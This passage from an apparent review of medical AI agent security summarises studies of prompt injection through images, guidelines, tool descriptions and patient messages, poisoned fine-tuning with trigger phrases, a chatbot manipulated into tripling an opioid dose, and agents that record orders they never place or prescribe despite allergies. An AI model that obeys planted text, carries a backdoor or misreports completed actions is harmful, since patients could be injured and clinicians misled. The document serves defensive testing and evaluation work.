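| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% |

The attack's success rate is best measured as roughly the increase in missed lesions, since the models also miss lesions without an attack. Reka Core missed 41% of lesions normally and 92% under attack, an increase of 51 percentage points. The models were already poor at detecting cancer, and no hospital should have relied on them. The experiment is better evidence about images as a route for attack. Patients often bring images from outside clinics on a disc, and the hospital has no control over what the disc contains.

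*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* found the same weakness in later models, which missed polyps in colonoscopy images after an attack. Asking a model to reason step by step did not reliably help. It raised Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy under attack from 42% to 67% but lowered that of OpenAI's o4-mini-high from 50% to 37%.

The renewal agent has little use for colonoscopy images, so attackers are more likely to reach it through the guidelines it retrieves. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* paired 500 clinical cases with genuine guidelines and altered copies, and tested whether agents could tell the two apart. They could not do so reliably, and they did worst on the alterations most likely to harm patients. They also tended to choose whichever source was listed first. An attacker who cannot write a convincing guideline might therefore do nearly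 as well by getting an unconvincing one to the top of the search results.

### Attacks on agents with tools

When an agent has tools, a tester can check what it did as well as what it wrote. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulated the software that agents use in 14 fields, including medicine. The medical agents diagnosed patients, planned treatment and prepared bills. An attack counted as successful only if the simulated system ended up in the state the attacker wanted, for example with an unnecessary scan ordered.

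In one case, the attack was in the description of a tool for ordering tests. An agent running GPT-5.4 correctly diagnosed internal haemorrhoids in a patient with rectal bleeding. A simple examination had already shown the haemorrhoids, but the agent also ordered a colonoscopy and an MRI scan that the patient did not need. It would still have received full marks on a benchmark that scores only the final diagnosis.

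The table shows the success rates of indirect attacks on four of the medical agents, by what the attacker wanted.

| Model in the agent | Wrong diagnosis | Needlessly expensive drug | Drug despite an allergy | Needless use of personal data | All eight goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.7% | 31.0% | 60.0% | 0% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 86.2% | 10.0% | 0% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.0% | 89.7% | 43.3% | 16.7% | 49.1% |
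| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.4% | 82.8% | 66.7% | 56.7% | 51.7% |

The agent running Claude Opus 4.6 has the best average (last column), but it prescribed a drug despite an allergy in 60% of attacks with that goal, six times as often as the agent running GPT-5.4. For a hospital choosing a renewal agent, the allergy column matters more than the average, because an allergic reaction can kill a patient, while an expensive drug wastes money.

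Even when the user simply told the agents to prescribe a drug to which the patient was allergic, they complied in 23% to 67% of cases. None complied with an equally blunt request to misuse personal data. Chen and colleagues suggest that safety training covers privacy well but allergies badly. The allergy request may also look less obviously wrong because doctors sometimes have good grounds to override a recorded allergy. Whatever the reason, an agent that takes messages from patients should not give those patients a doctor's authority.

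Direct attacks on the medical agents generally worked better than indirect ones. Against Claude Opus 4.6, 54.7% of direct attacks succeeded, compared with 16.6% of indirect ones. The harness, the software around the model, also affected some attacks. Moving GPT-5.2 from one harness to another cut the success rate of direct attacks from 71.1% to 43.1% but left the rate for indirect attacks almost unchanged, at 47.2% and 48.2%. Testing the foundation model alone would have missed the harness's effect on direct attacks.

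These percentages depend on how the researchers picked the attacks. They refined each one until it worked against an agent running GPT-5.1, then replayed it unchanged against the others. Random attempts by an amateur would probably succeed less often, while an attacker who adjusted the attack to each agent would probably succeed more often.

There is less evidence on other channels. *Emerging Cyber Attack Risks of Medical AI Agents* (2025) tested medical agents with web and email tools by planting hostile text in web pages. The attack got false information into the answers of an agent running DeepSeek-R1 in up to 90% of cases and manipulated the recommendations of one running OpenAI's o1-mini in 36%.

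*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier attack on agents' stored memory that used only ordinary queries. Under idealised conditions, the attack planted its text in memory in over 95% of attempts and reached its goal in 70%. Sunil and colleagues note that few researchers have studied how well such attacks work in realistic use. The risk should be much greater where an agent uses one memory for many patients than where it keeps a separate memory for each.

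Several agents working together might catch an attack that one would miss, but a second agent is a much weaker check than it appears when the hostile text is in the patient's record, because every agent reads it. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) points out that earlier studies of medical agent teams usually corrupted one member or the discussion itself, so the others still read clean material and could disagree.

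### Altered instructions and poisoned models

A hospital also has to trust the companies that supply the agent. Yang and colleagues tested two ways a supplier, or someone who had broken into a supplier's systems, could abuse that trust. They used summaries of 1,200 real discharge notes from a Boston hospital, keeping 200 for testing. In the first attack, they added a malicious instruction to the developer's prompt, which users never see. In the second, they fine-tuned the model, training it further on examples whose answers they had made harmful.

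| What GPT-4o recommended | Normal | Altered prompt | Clean fine-tuning | Poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccination | 88.1% | 6.5% | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| A dangerous drug combination | 1.0% | 61.2% | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| An MRI scan | 29.9% | 93.5% | 45.5% | 97.0% |

The altered prompt worked largely because models are supposed to obey their developer. The result is therefore weak evidence of a flaw in the model, but it shows how much harm a dishonest supplier could do without changing the model.

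Poisoned fine-tuning is harder to discover. Yang and colleagues tested the fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o on three standard medical question sets. On MedQA, a set of exam questions, the model that recommended dangerous drug combinations scored 80.2%, compared with 80.8% for its clean counterpart. The model that ordered unnecessary tests scored 81.5%, slightly higher than its clean counterpart's 80.2%. The largest drop on any set was 6.5 percentage points, for the drug-combination model on PubMedQA. A hospital would be unlikely to notice even that drop, because it would have no clean copy to compare the model with.

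The attack needed a lot of bad data. The models in the table were trained only on poisoned examples, and smaller shares had weaker effects. Other studies suggest that much less can be enough when the attacker has a different goal. Goh and colleagues describe one in which a model became more likely to produce harmful medical content when false medical statements made up only 0.001% of its training text. In another, 100 poisoned examples led to biased answers whenever a chosen phrase appeared in the prompt. They also cite research by Anthropic in which hidden behaviour of this kind remained after the usual safety training. The maker of the renewal agent therefore can't assume that its fine-tuning will fix a foundation model that somebody else has compromised.

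### Are these attacks realistic?

Sceptics raise two objections: that the experiments give the attacker access few people have, and that companies have since replaced the models. Both are partly right. For a patient to come to harm, several things have to go wrong in turn:

chance of harm = chance that someone tries × chance that the text reaches the agent × chance that the agent follows it × chance that no other control stops the action × chance that the action injures the patient

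Most of the studies above measure only how often the model follows hostile text that has already reached it, so a 94% success rate doesn't mean that 94% of patients, or even of attackers' targets, would be harmed.

The objection about access is strongest against the browser attack. Lee and colleagues consider malicious browser extensions and compromised plug-ins realistic, and they probably are, but an attacker who controls a patient's browser could change the advice on the screen without manipulating the model. The attacker has more to gain from manipulating an agent, because changing what it receives might cause it to send a prescription to a pharmacy, which changing the patient's screen would not do.

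Attackers need much less access to use other channels. Every patient can send the renewal agent a message, and many outside clinics can send the hospital a letter. BJGP Life's *Prompt injection attacks an inherent vulnerability of healthcare AI agents* describes a similar agent that would process a general practice's incoming letters and arrange tests. As a warning, it cites a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that could have exposed sensitive information without the user clicking on anything. For the renewal agent, this difference in access is a good reason to worry more about messages and letters than about poisoned training data.

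The three lightweight models in the JAMA Network Open study were already dated when it appeared, so 94.4% can't be taken as the failure rate of a current product. In Chen and colleagues' medical tests, newer models usually resisted indirect attacks better. In one harness, attacks succeeded 47.2% of the time against GPT-5.2 and 37.5% against GPT-5.4. In another, they succeeded 48.2% of the time against GPT-5.2 and 19.1% against GPT-5.5. But Yang and colleagues found Llama 3.3 easier to manipulate than the earlier Llama 2 models.

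Even the lower success rates leave a high risk if an attacker can try repeatedly. If an attack works 16.6% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.166)¹⁰, or about 84%. Real attempts are not fully independent, since an agent that resists a letter once will often resist a similar one, but a patient with a messaging account can easily vary the wording.

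In January 2026, the security company Mindgard manipulated a chatbot made by Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah. According to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026), the chatbot accepted false regulatory updates, tripled the standard dose of the opioid OxyContin and reclassified methamphetamine as an unrestricted treatment. Mindgard told Doctronic about the flaws that month, and Axios reports that Doctronic's support system closed the ticket twice.

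Doctronic replied that Mindgard had tested its public chatbot, not the system in the state pilot. In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot* (2026), Doctronic's co-chief executive Matt Pavelle said the pilot system takes medications from the patient's records, checks doses against outside databases and can renew only what a clinician has already prescribed. The chatbot might agree to triple an opioid dose, but it has no means of doing so. Mindgard's chief science officer, Peter Garraghan, said his company could not prove or disprove that a separate version existed. Mindgard sells tools for finding such flaws, and both companies have a commercial interest in the outcome.

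Doctronic has the stronger argument about opioids, provided that the surrounding software does refuse every order for them. Pavelle also doubted that there was much of a black market for statins, the cholesterol drugs that are typical of the pilot's list. But an impatient patient might still manipulate the system to get a blood thinner renewed without a physician's review. The patient wouldn't have to ask for a new drug or a higher dose, because the system has permission to renew the prescription if it overlooks a warning sign. Doctronic says that unusual behaviour goes to a physician automatically and that a second AI system monitors conversations for risk. Those controls might well catch such a patient, but Doctronic gave no figures in its reply on how often they do.

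## How should resistance to manipulation be tested before release?

A manufacturer can measure how often its controls catch a manipulative patient by having people attack the finished product before release. For the renewal agent, the test could have eight steps:

1. List every channel through which other people's text can reach the agent.
2. Choose the harms that matter most to patients.
3. Write the test cases in pairs, one with an attack and an identical one without it.
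4. Run both with all of the product's defences switched on.
5. Let the testers change their attacks after seeing how the product responds.
6. Repeat each attack, since the same text can fail once and succeed the next time.
7. Have clinicians grade the harm that each result could cause.
8. Fix the weaknesses, then retest with attacks that the developers have not seen.

None of the studies described below followed all eight steps on a finished clinical product, but each step has some evidence behind it.

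### Channels and harms

The list of channels has to come from the finished product, because the manufacturer creates some of them. In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Liam Kearns tested an agent that writes medical reports on five low-cost models. The original application kept part of the model's input on the user's device, where any logged-in user could alter it, and attacks through this channel succeeded in 59% of trials. Kearns closed the channel by assembling the input on the server. The renewal agent could have a similar weak point if, for example, the dispensing history included a comment field that any pharmacy could fill in.

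The choice of which harms to test can change the result even more. Kearns's redesign also split the work between several agents and gave each one only the data and tools it needed. Attacks aimed at something outside the report, such as disclosing records or misusing a tool, succeeded 21.7% of the time before the redesign and 2.5% afterwards. The success rate of attacks on the diagnosis itself fell only from 58.8% to 40.0%, and for those that arrived through ordinary clinical text fields it hardly fell, from 76.7% to 73.3%.

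A manufacturer that tested only for data theft could therefore have announced a near-perfect result for a product that still reported the attacker's diagnosis in two of every five attempts. The exact percentages are tentative because Kearns sorted the attacks by goal after seeing the results. But the gap is wide, and a plausible cause is that the agent needs permission to write diagnoses to do its job.

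For the renewal agent, the list of harms should start with wrong renewals: a blood thinner for a patient who is bleeding, metformin for one with failing kidneys, or a drug a specialist has stopped. It should also include missed renewals, because a patient whose epilepsy drug runs out may have a seizure.

### A control for every attack

A control shows which mistakes the agent makes without any attacker. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on simulated documentation tasks. Most cases came in two versions, one clean and one with a misleading statement in an outside document. Without extra safeguards, the agents made a high-severity error in 25.0% of runs on the misleading versions and 14.9% on the clean ones, so the misleading statement probably accounted for about 10 percentage points of the error rate. *Confidently Wrong*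 (2026), a study of software that detects prompt injection, also subtracts a baseline measured on clean documents.

Comparing each attacked case with its own control gives more information than subtracting one failure total from the other. Suppose the renewal agent makes an unsafe renewal in 30 of 200 attacked cases and 10 of their 200 controls. Subtraction gives 20 extra failures, or 10 percentage points. The pairs might show that 8 cases failed in both versions, 22 only under attack and 2 only without it. The agent needs better clinical reasoning to fix the 8 and better defences to fix the 22. The other 2 are probably chance, since an agent can answer the same request differently on different days.

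Both versions should pass through everything a real request would, including filters, permissions and the rules for sending a case to a clinician. Otherwise the test measures a different system from the one intended for release.

### Attackers who adapt

How well a product resists a fixed list of attacks may be very different from how well it resists a human attacker. The US government demonstrated this in an experiment on agent hijacking, its term for indirect prompt injection that leads an agent to take harmful actions. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes the experiment.

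The centre used AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks from researchers at ETH Zurich. Its agent ran on Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models. The strongest existing attack it tried succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using a random selection of the office tasks. On office tasks they had held back, the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about a particular hospital's system.

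The model is now two years old, and neither percentage measures how often a current agent would fail. But the problem with fixed lists has persisted. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of these defences originally had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attackers beat most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. They hijacked every model at least once, but succeeded far more often against some than others. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. A manufacturer that starts from an existing collection of attacks should therefore prefer those that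 have worked on a resistant model.

A tester of the renewal agent might pose as a patient, see that the agent has sent the request to a clinician, and try again through a different channel. The manufacturer should probably tell the testers how its defences work, because a former employee or a supplier may know, and a defence that works only while it stays secret provides little assurance.

### Repeated attempts

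CAISI also took five hijacking tasks and tried each attack 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% over 25 attempts. With an independent 57% chance on every attempt, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded. Some attacks must therefore have kept failing, and a tester can't calculate the success rate over repeated attempts from the rate for a single attempt.

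The tasks also differed greatly in the damage they would do, from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files, so CAISI recommends reporting the results for each task separately.

Newer models show the same pattern. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's own February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt at an attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, at least one attack had got through in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, even without safeguards. The coding result would therefore not show how well a product with a graphical interface resists attack, even if the product used the same model.

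Testers should report both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of cases in which at least one attempt succeeds. Suppose they make 20 attempts on each of 50 cases, and 40 of the 1,000 attempts (4%) succeed. If all 40 successes came from two cases, 4% of the cases are vulnerable, and the developers have two specific problems to fix. If the successes are spread over 30 cases, 60% of the cases are vulnerable to someone who keeps trying.

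Testers should make as many attempts as a real attacker could. A patient can send the renewal agent dozens of messages in a month. If the product locks an account after three suspicious messages, testers should leave the lock on and record what they can get the agent to do.

### Grading the harm and retesting

Software can check whether the agent sent a prescription, but a clinician has to judge what the prescription would do to the patient. For the *MPIB* benchmark, Lee and colleagues had two medical experts grade the same 300 answers from 0 to 4 without knowing which model had written them. Their agreement was 0.62, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But on the most important question, whether the harm was severe (grade 3 or above), they agreed in 97.3% of cases.

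Language models were less consistent graders. When grading attacks made through documents, two alternative judge models agreed with the main one about severe harm only 75% to 79% of the time. A manufacturer could use a model to sort thousands of results, but clinicians should grade at least every attacked case in which a prescription reached the pharmacy, without being told which cases contained an attack. Kearns wrote, ran and scored all the attacks alone, which leaves the borderline cases open to doubt.

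Once developers have seen an attack, they can block that particular text without fixing the underlying weakness. The retest therefore needs new attacks, preferably from people who did not build the product. It should also repeat the old attacks and the untouched cases, because a repair can cause new failures. In Kearns's study, 43 attacks stopped working after the redesign, but 5 others started working. Those 5 may be due to chance, because each attack ran only once per design, and repeated runs would have shown whether they were.

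### Four measures to report together

A test report needs at least four numbers: the attack success rate, the rate of severe harm under attack, accuracy on untouched cases and over-refusal. The table compares four invented versions of the renewal agent. In this example, 70% of untouched requests should be renewed and the rest should go to a clinician. Over-refusal is the share of renewable requests that the agent sends to a clinician.

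| Version | Attack success | Severe harm under attack | Accuracy on untouched cases | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defences | 60% | 25% | 97% | 1% |
| Sends everything to a clinician | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Defence X | 5% | 5% | 96% | 2% |
| Defence Y | 15% | 1% | 95% | 4% |

The version without defences has the best accuracy and the lowest over-refusal, but an attacker can control it more than half the time. The version that sends everything to a clinician is perfectly secure but does no useful work. Defence X allows a third as many successful attacks as Defence Y. But in 1,000 attacked cases, X would allow 50 severe harms, while Y would allow 10 severe harms and 140 milder ones. Most hospitals would probably choose Y, although the milder harms would still need attention.

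Real defences involve similar trade-offs. Lee and colleagues tested a defence that cleaned up both the user's question and the retrieved documents. On Meditron-70B, a medical model, it reduced severely harmful answers to document attacks from 53.1% to 37.5% but increased refusals of harmless questions from 16.0% to 33.6%. On Qwen-2.5-72B, those refusals rose only from 3.1% to 3.8%. A defence's side effects on one model are therefore a poor guide to its side effects on another.

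Making a system more secure doesn't always make it less accurate. In Kearns's tests, the share of accurate reports rose from 72.5% to 86.5% with the redesign, perhaps because each agent had a simpler task. The main drawback was that the reports took longer with every model.

### Checking judgments against findings

Many defences look for text that gives the model an instruction. They tend to miss text that reads like an ordinary clinical opinion, which can be just as effective. In *The Model Knows Better* (October 2026), Fardin Ahsan Sakib and two colleagues at George Mason University tried a different approach. They had noticed that in 84% to 89% of cases where a model followed a planted opinion, it rejected the same text when asked separately whether the patient's findings supported it.

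The defence starts after the system has made a decision. A small model sorts every sentence of the record into findings, such as symptoms and test results, and judgments, such as diagnoses and recommendations. If any judgment supports the decision, a larger model checks every judgment against the findings and general medical knowledge. The software deletes the judgments that fail, and the system decides again. If someone has planted an opinion that metformin is safe for a patient with a kidney filtration rate of 28, the check should remove it.

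Sakib and colleagues tested the defence on MedQA exam questions, using single models and teams of agents. They counted an attack as successful when it changed the system's correct answer to the one the attacker had chosen. For the rewritten attacks in the last row, a model received each answer and could revise the attack text up to five times.

| Attacks | Success without the defence | Success with the defence |
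|---|---|---|
| Eight fixed attacks on 591 questions | 22–61% | 4–7% |
| Attacks designed around the defence, 100 questions | 19–52% | 3–14% |
| Attacks rewritten after each answer, 100 questions | 54–84% | 27–35% |

With the best existing defence, the fixed attacks still succeeded 10% to 24% of the time. Accuracy on questions without an attack changed by no more than 0.4 percentage points. The cost, about $2 per 1,000 records, is unlikely to deter anyone.

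A manufacturer with these results could claim that its product resists eight known attacks on exam-style cases far better with the defence than without it, with almost no loss of accuracy. It could not present 4–7% as the risk from a determined attacker, who succeeded about a third of the time after a few rewrites. It also could not assume the same performance on real records, which are longer and spread over many notes. The defence relies on the findings being correct, so it offers no protection if somebody changes the kidney result.

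The check can also delete honest advice when the rest of the record doesn't explain it. In one setup, a truthful specialist note raised accuracy from 89% to 98%, but accuracy was only 93% with the check on. On the hardest question set, a truthful note raised accuracy from 37% to 83%, and the check cut it back to 52%. This weakness would matter a great deal for the renewal agent, because the check might discard a specialist's letter that tells a patient to stop metformin without giving a reason. The test cases therefore need genuine letters with surprising advice as well as planted ones.

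### Rules and a second model

Another option is to check each action just before the agent carries it out. Eminovic and colleagues compared three arrangements in October 2026. In the first, the agents had only basic permissions. The second added 11 fixed rules, such as that a cited report must exist and be current. The third added a second language model that looked for contradictions, omissions and unjustified certainty. Six agents worked through 91 versions of 48 invented cases under each arrangement, a total of 1,638 runs.

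In one case, a CT scan showed an unexpected clot in the lung, and there was no record that anyone had told the treating team. An agent's draft summary of the scan also listed a finding from an earlier chest X-ray as "communicated", so a reader might have concluded that the team already knew the CT results. A rule blocked the entry because the cited report belonged to a different examination. The agent removed it and asked for someone to report the clot in person.

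| Safeguards | Runs with a high-severity error | Blocks that were unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% | none possible |
| Permissions and rules | 16.7% | 125 of 196 (64%) |
| Permissions, rules and a second model | 13.2% | 404 of 595 (68%) |

The rules alone may have had no effect, since the 95% confidence interval for the change in errors ran from a fall of 6.1 percentage points to a rise of 0.5. The rules and the second model together reduced errors by 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 9.5). The researchers didn't test the second model without the rules, so the study doesn't show which kind of check works better. A much stronger second model did not reduce errors further in the two agents the researchers tried it with.

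The unnecessary blocks did not measurably reduce the number of tasks the agents completed, because they could revise their work and try again. But if a hospital sent every block to a clinician for review, two out of three reviews would be wasted.

Even with both layers, 17.4% of the runs on misleading versions ended in a high-severity error. The agents opened the misleading document in 83% of runs, whether or not they went on to make a mistake. They had usually read the false statement and believed it. Fixed rules are poorly suited to catching false statements, because these can appear in a real, current document about the right patient.

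From these results, a manufacturer could claim that the two layers cut serious documentation errors by about a third on average in a simulation with six agents. It could not promise a reduction for its own agent, because the effect was too small to measure reliably in any single one. The choice of agent affected error rates more than the safeguards did. With permissions only, error rates ranged from 7.3% for the best agent to 27.1% for the worst.

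The study doesn't support a claim about attackers either, because the misleading statements contained no instructions and nobody adapted them. In a small separate check during development, the second model stopped 24 of 25 scripted actions that followed injected instructions. That is encouraging, but the scripted actions didn't change after a failure, as an attacker's might.

### Can any finite test show security?

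Critics of security testing are right that no number of passed tests proves a product is secure, because attackers can write endless variations and testers can try only some of them. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's tests of Opus 5, no attack on a browser agent succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. But in a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for the previous model. Anthropic has since described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect injection. Even so, that model could still fail in the future, and OpenAI has said that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

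A failed test is much more conclusive than a passed one. If a published attack makes the renewal agent ignore a warning sign, the manufacturer knows about the weakness and can fix it before an attacker finds it. Passing the same test after the repair rules out only the attacks that anyone could copy from the literature. The test can't prove security, but skipping it would leave the product open to those attacks.

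Tests also show where to stop relying on the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds while trying to extract secrets. It made more than 20,000 attacks against nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The defence that held used ordinary code to check the model's output, and it let no secret through in 15,000 attacks.

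Code can recognise a known secret more easily than an unsafe prescription, but some unsafe prescriptions are also easy to recognise. For example, ordinary code can look up the date of the last kidney test and refuse a metformin renewal if the test is too old, whatever the model has read. In Kearns's study, models tried six times to use a tool in the way an injected instruction specified, and the software refused each time. Kearns also suggests letting code copy clinical values straight from trusted tools into the finished report, so that the model cannot alter them, but has not yet tested this.

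Some risk will remain where the decision depends on judgment, and the manufacturer can respond by narrowing what the agent may do. Goh and colleagues recommend that a first clinical deployment cover only clearly bounded functions and that clinicians approve high-impact actions. Suppose adaptive testers get the renewal agent to renew a blood thinner despite signs of bleeding in 6 of 200 cases, always by using an outside letter. If the manufacturer can't fix this, it can have the software send every blood thinner request to a clinician when the record contains a new outside letter. The agent could still renew statins by itself.

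After a retest, the manufacturer might claim that testers who knew the defences and had 20 attempts per case could not get this version to renew a blood thinner based on an outside letter. A new attack could still succeed, but a hospital would know which version, drug, channel and amount of effort the evidence covers.

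## What has to be tested because the system acts as well as answers?

The renewal agent can harm a patient even when nobody attacks it and its medical knowledge is sound. It may correctly identify metformin as dangerous for someone with failing kidneys, but still open the wrong patient's kidney test results. The table lists such failures, with invented examples.

| Failure | What the renewal agent might do |
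|---|---|
| Wrong patient | Read the results of another patient with the same name |
| Wrong tool or code | Search for a different blood test from the one the rule requires |
| Undetected tool error | Treat an incomplete list of results as complete |
| Step outside its permissions | Change a dose to match a new clinic letter |
| Irreversible step without a check | Send the prescription before reading the allergy list |
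| False completion | Tell the patient the drug is ready when the pharmacy never got the order |
| Lost handover | Put an urgent case in the queue of a clinician who is on leave |
| Missed escalation | Renew a blood thinner after the patient mentions black stools |
| Needless escalation | Send a routine statin renewal to a clinician while the patient runs out |

The order of steps matters more for an agent than for a chatbot. *ATBench* (2026), a collection of agent runs for safety research, includes one in which an agent set a patient's COVID-19 status to positive. The software then returned a message confirming the update and warning that the result was unverified and conflicted with a negative laboratory record. The agent could read this warning only after it had changed the status.

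Escalation is hard to score because an agent can be right or wrong to ask for help. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* separates reviews that policy requires, escalations that real uncertainty justifies, and rescues from tasks the agent should have managed, and counts only the rescues as failures. This scoring misses cases the agent should have escalated but didn't, which are probably the most dangerous. To find them, testers need cases in which clinicians have agreed beforehand that the agent should stop.

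### One bad renewal, step by step

Suppose a woman who has taken metformin for years asks for another 90 days' supply. The agent opens the right record, finds the drug on her medication list and requests her kidney test results from the laboratory system. She has 23 results, but the system returns 20 at a time, oldest first. The last result on the first page is ten months old and normal, which satisfies the hospital's 12-month rule. Last week's result, a filtration rate of 28, is on the second page, which the agent never requests.

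The agent sends the renewal to the pharmacy. It writes in the record that her latest kidney test was normal, and tells her the tablets will be ready that afternoon. No clinician sees the case, because the agent found no reason to escalate it. The next person to read the note may well repeat the mistake.

The model would probably pass an exam question about metformin and a filtration rate of 28. To find this fault, a tester has to run the whole agent on a record with more results than fit on one page, then check which result it used. A software safeguard that checks the date of the result the agent supplies would let this renewal through, but one that fetches the newest result itself would stop it.

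### Simulated health records

Testers can look for such faults in a simulated health record without putting anyone at risk. They load de-identified patient records onto a server that accepts the same kinds of request as a hospital's system, usually in a standard format called FHIR. The agent receives an instruction and a list of tools, and each tool call becomes a request to read or write to the record. Grading software then compares the agent's answer, or the orders it placed, with what physicians specified.

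*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) is one of the first of these environments, with 300 tasks and the records of 100 patients. In one type of task, the agent must order a potassium supplement if a patient's latest level is below 3.5. The instructed dose is 10 units of potassium for every 0.1 below that level, so a patient at 3.2 needs 30 units. The agent has eight rounds to find the result, calculate the dose and write a valid order.

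*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) uses longer tasks, adapted from real cases where a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Each task starts with a fresh copy of the server, and the agent's orders change the simulated record. The 100 tasks contain 670 checkpoints, such as finding a particular result, calculating a risk score or prescribing the right dose. Code grades some checkpoints, and a language model helps to grade the rest.

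| | MedAgentBench | PhysicianBench |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 300 short tasks of 10 types | 100 long tasks from 21 specialties |
| Length | At most 8 rounds | 27 tool calls on average |
| Orders | Software checks them but does not carry them out | Appear in the simulated record |
| Best model when published | 69.67% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2025) | 46.3% at the first attempt (GPT-5.5, May 2026) |

Actions need to be scored separately from information retrieval, as MedAgentBench's original results show. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 85.33% of the tasks that only required finding information and 54% of those that required an action. By July 2026, scores were far higher. *Cura 1T* (2026), which describes a model for health care, reports 94.0% for that model and 93.7% for the best general-purpose model in its comparison. A version that the developers trained specifically for this benchmark reached 97.3%.

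Cura 1T's developers started from a model that often chose the right action but wrote an order that the server rejected, for example because a required field was missing. They fixed much of this by training it on artificial examples of the same kinds of order for new patients. That is a reasonable way to improve a product, but it makes the higher score weaker evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar kinds of order. In the original MedAgentBench, agents received a success message for every readable order, so the benchmark could not test whether an agent notices when an order fails.

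The 46% score on PhysicianBench leaves more room for improvement, but it sounds worse than it is because an agent passes a task only if it completes all of it. Tasks have 6.7 checkpoints on average, so an agent that passed each checkpoint 89% of the time, independently of the others, would complete about 46% of tasks (0.89^6.7). The whole-task score is still the useful one for a hospital, since a patient gains little from an agent that reads the record correctly and then prescribes the wrong dose. GPT-5.5 succeeded in all three attempts on only 28% of tasks.

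On average across the 12 models, half of the failed checkpoints involved clinical reasoning and 19% involved carrying out an action. Liu and colleagues looked more closely at GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 and found that the most common action failure was writing the correct order in the note but never creating it. The renewal agent could do the same, and the next clinician to read its note would think the patient has her tablets.

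GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's strongest model, so the best score on PhysicianBench today would probably be higher. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on a different set of 75 health-care tasks, and no agent was best in every category. GPT-6 Astra passed all 11 tasks that involved predicting clinical events or survival, but no agent passed more than 3 of the 10 CT tasks.

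Some hospital software has no interface for agents, so they must use the screen as a person would. *MedUIGym* (2026) simulates this with 15,739 tasks in which agents read screenshots and operate a mouse and keyboard. Agents can also access the same records through tool calls. A manufacturer that plans to use both routes could compare them, since an agent that never picks the wrong patient through a tool call might still click on the wrong row.

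### The right result by an unsafe route

Goal completion is the share of tasks that end in the right state. Completion under policy is the share that do so without the agent breaking any rule.

Suppose two versions of the renewal agent receive the same metformin request from a patient with a recent, normal kidney test. Version A reads the test before renewing the drug, while version B renews it without reading the test. Both send the pharmacy the same order, so both get credit for goal completion, but only A gets credit for completion under policy.

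Version B succeeded by chance, and a test set can hide how much its score depends on chance. If 95 of 100 test patients have healthy kidneys, B will score 95% on goal completion by renewing metformin for all 100, including the five for whom it should not. Its completion under policy is zero because it never opens a kidney test.

The names can mislead because CHAI's definition of goal completion already excludes unsafe or unauthorised actions. Two manufacturers could use the same term for different measures. It would be safer to report how many tasks ended in the right state and, separately, in how many of those the system followed every rule.

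*ST-WebAgentBench* (2024) tested agents that use websites and introduced completion under policy, the share of tasks completed while following all the rules. Fewer than two-thirds of the agents' successes followed all the rules, and completion under policy fell from 18.2% to 7.1% as the number of rules for a task rose beyond five. Those agents are now old, but a prescribing agent would easily have more than five rules to follow.

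Estimates for later models vary widely. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined three models on simulated customer service for airlines and shops. Depending on the model and the type of task, 27% to 78% of the runs scored as successful contained a violation. Violations included misstating a policy or ignoring a customer's preference, as well as taking a forbidden action. GPT-5 judged all the runs, including its own, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

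A clinical experiment found a much lower rate. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, ran two models on MedAgentBench tasks and checked their steps against a set of rules. Of the 587 runs that the benchmark's own grader passed, 9 (1.5%) broke a rule. In all nine, the agent was right to order nothing but had not looked up the laboratory result that justified the decision. The tasks were short and the checker covered few rules, which probably explains much of the difference.

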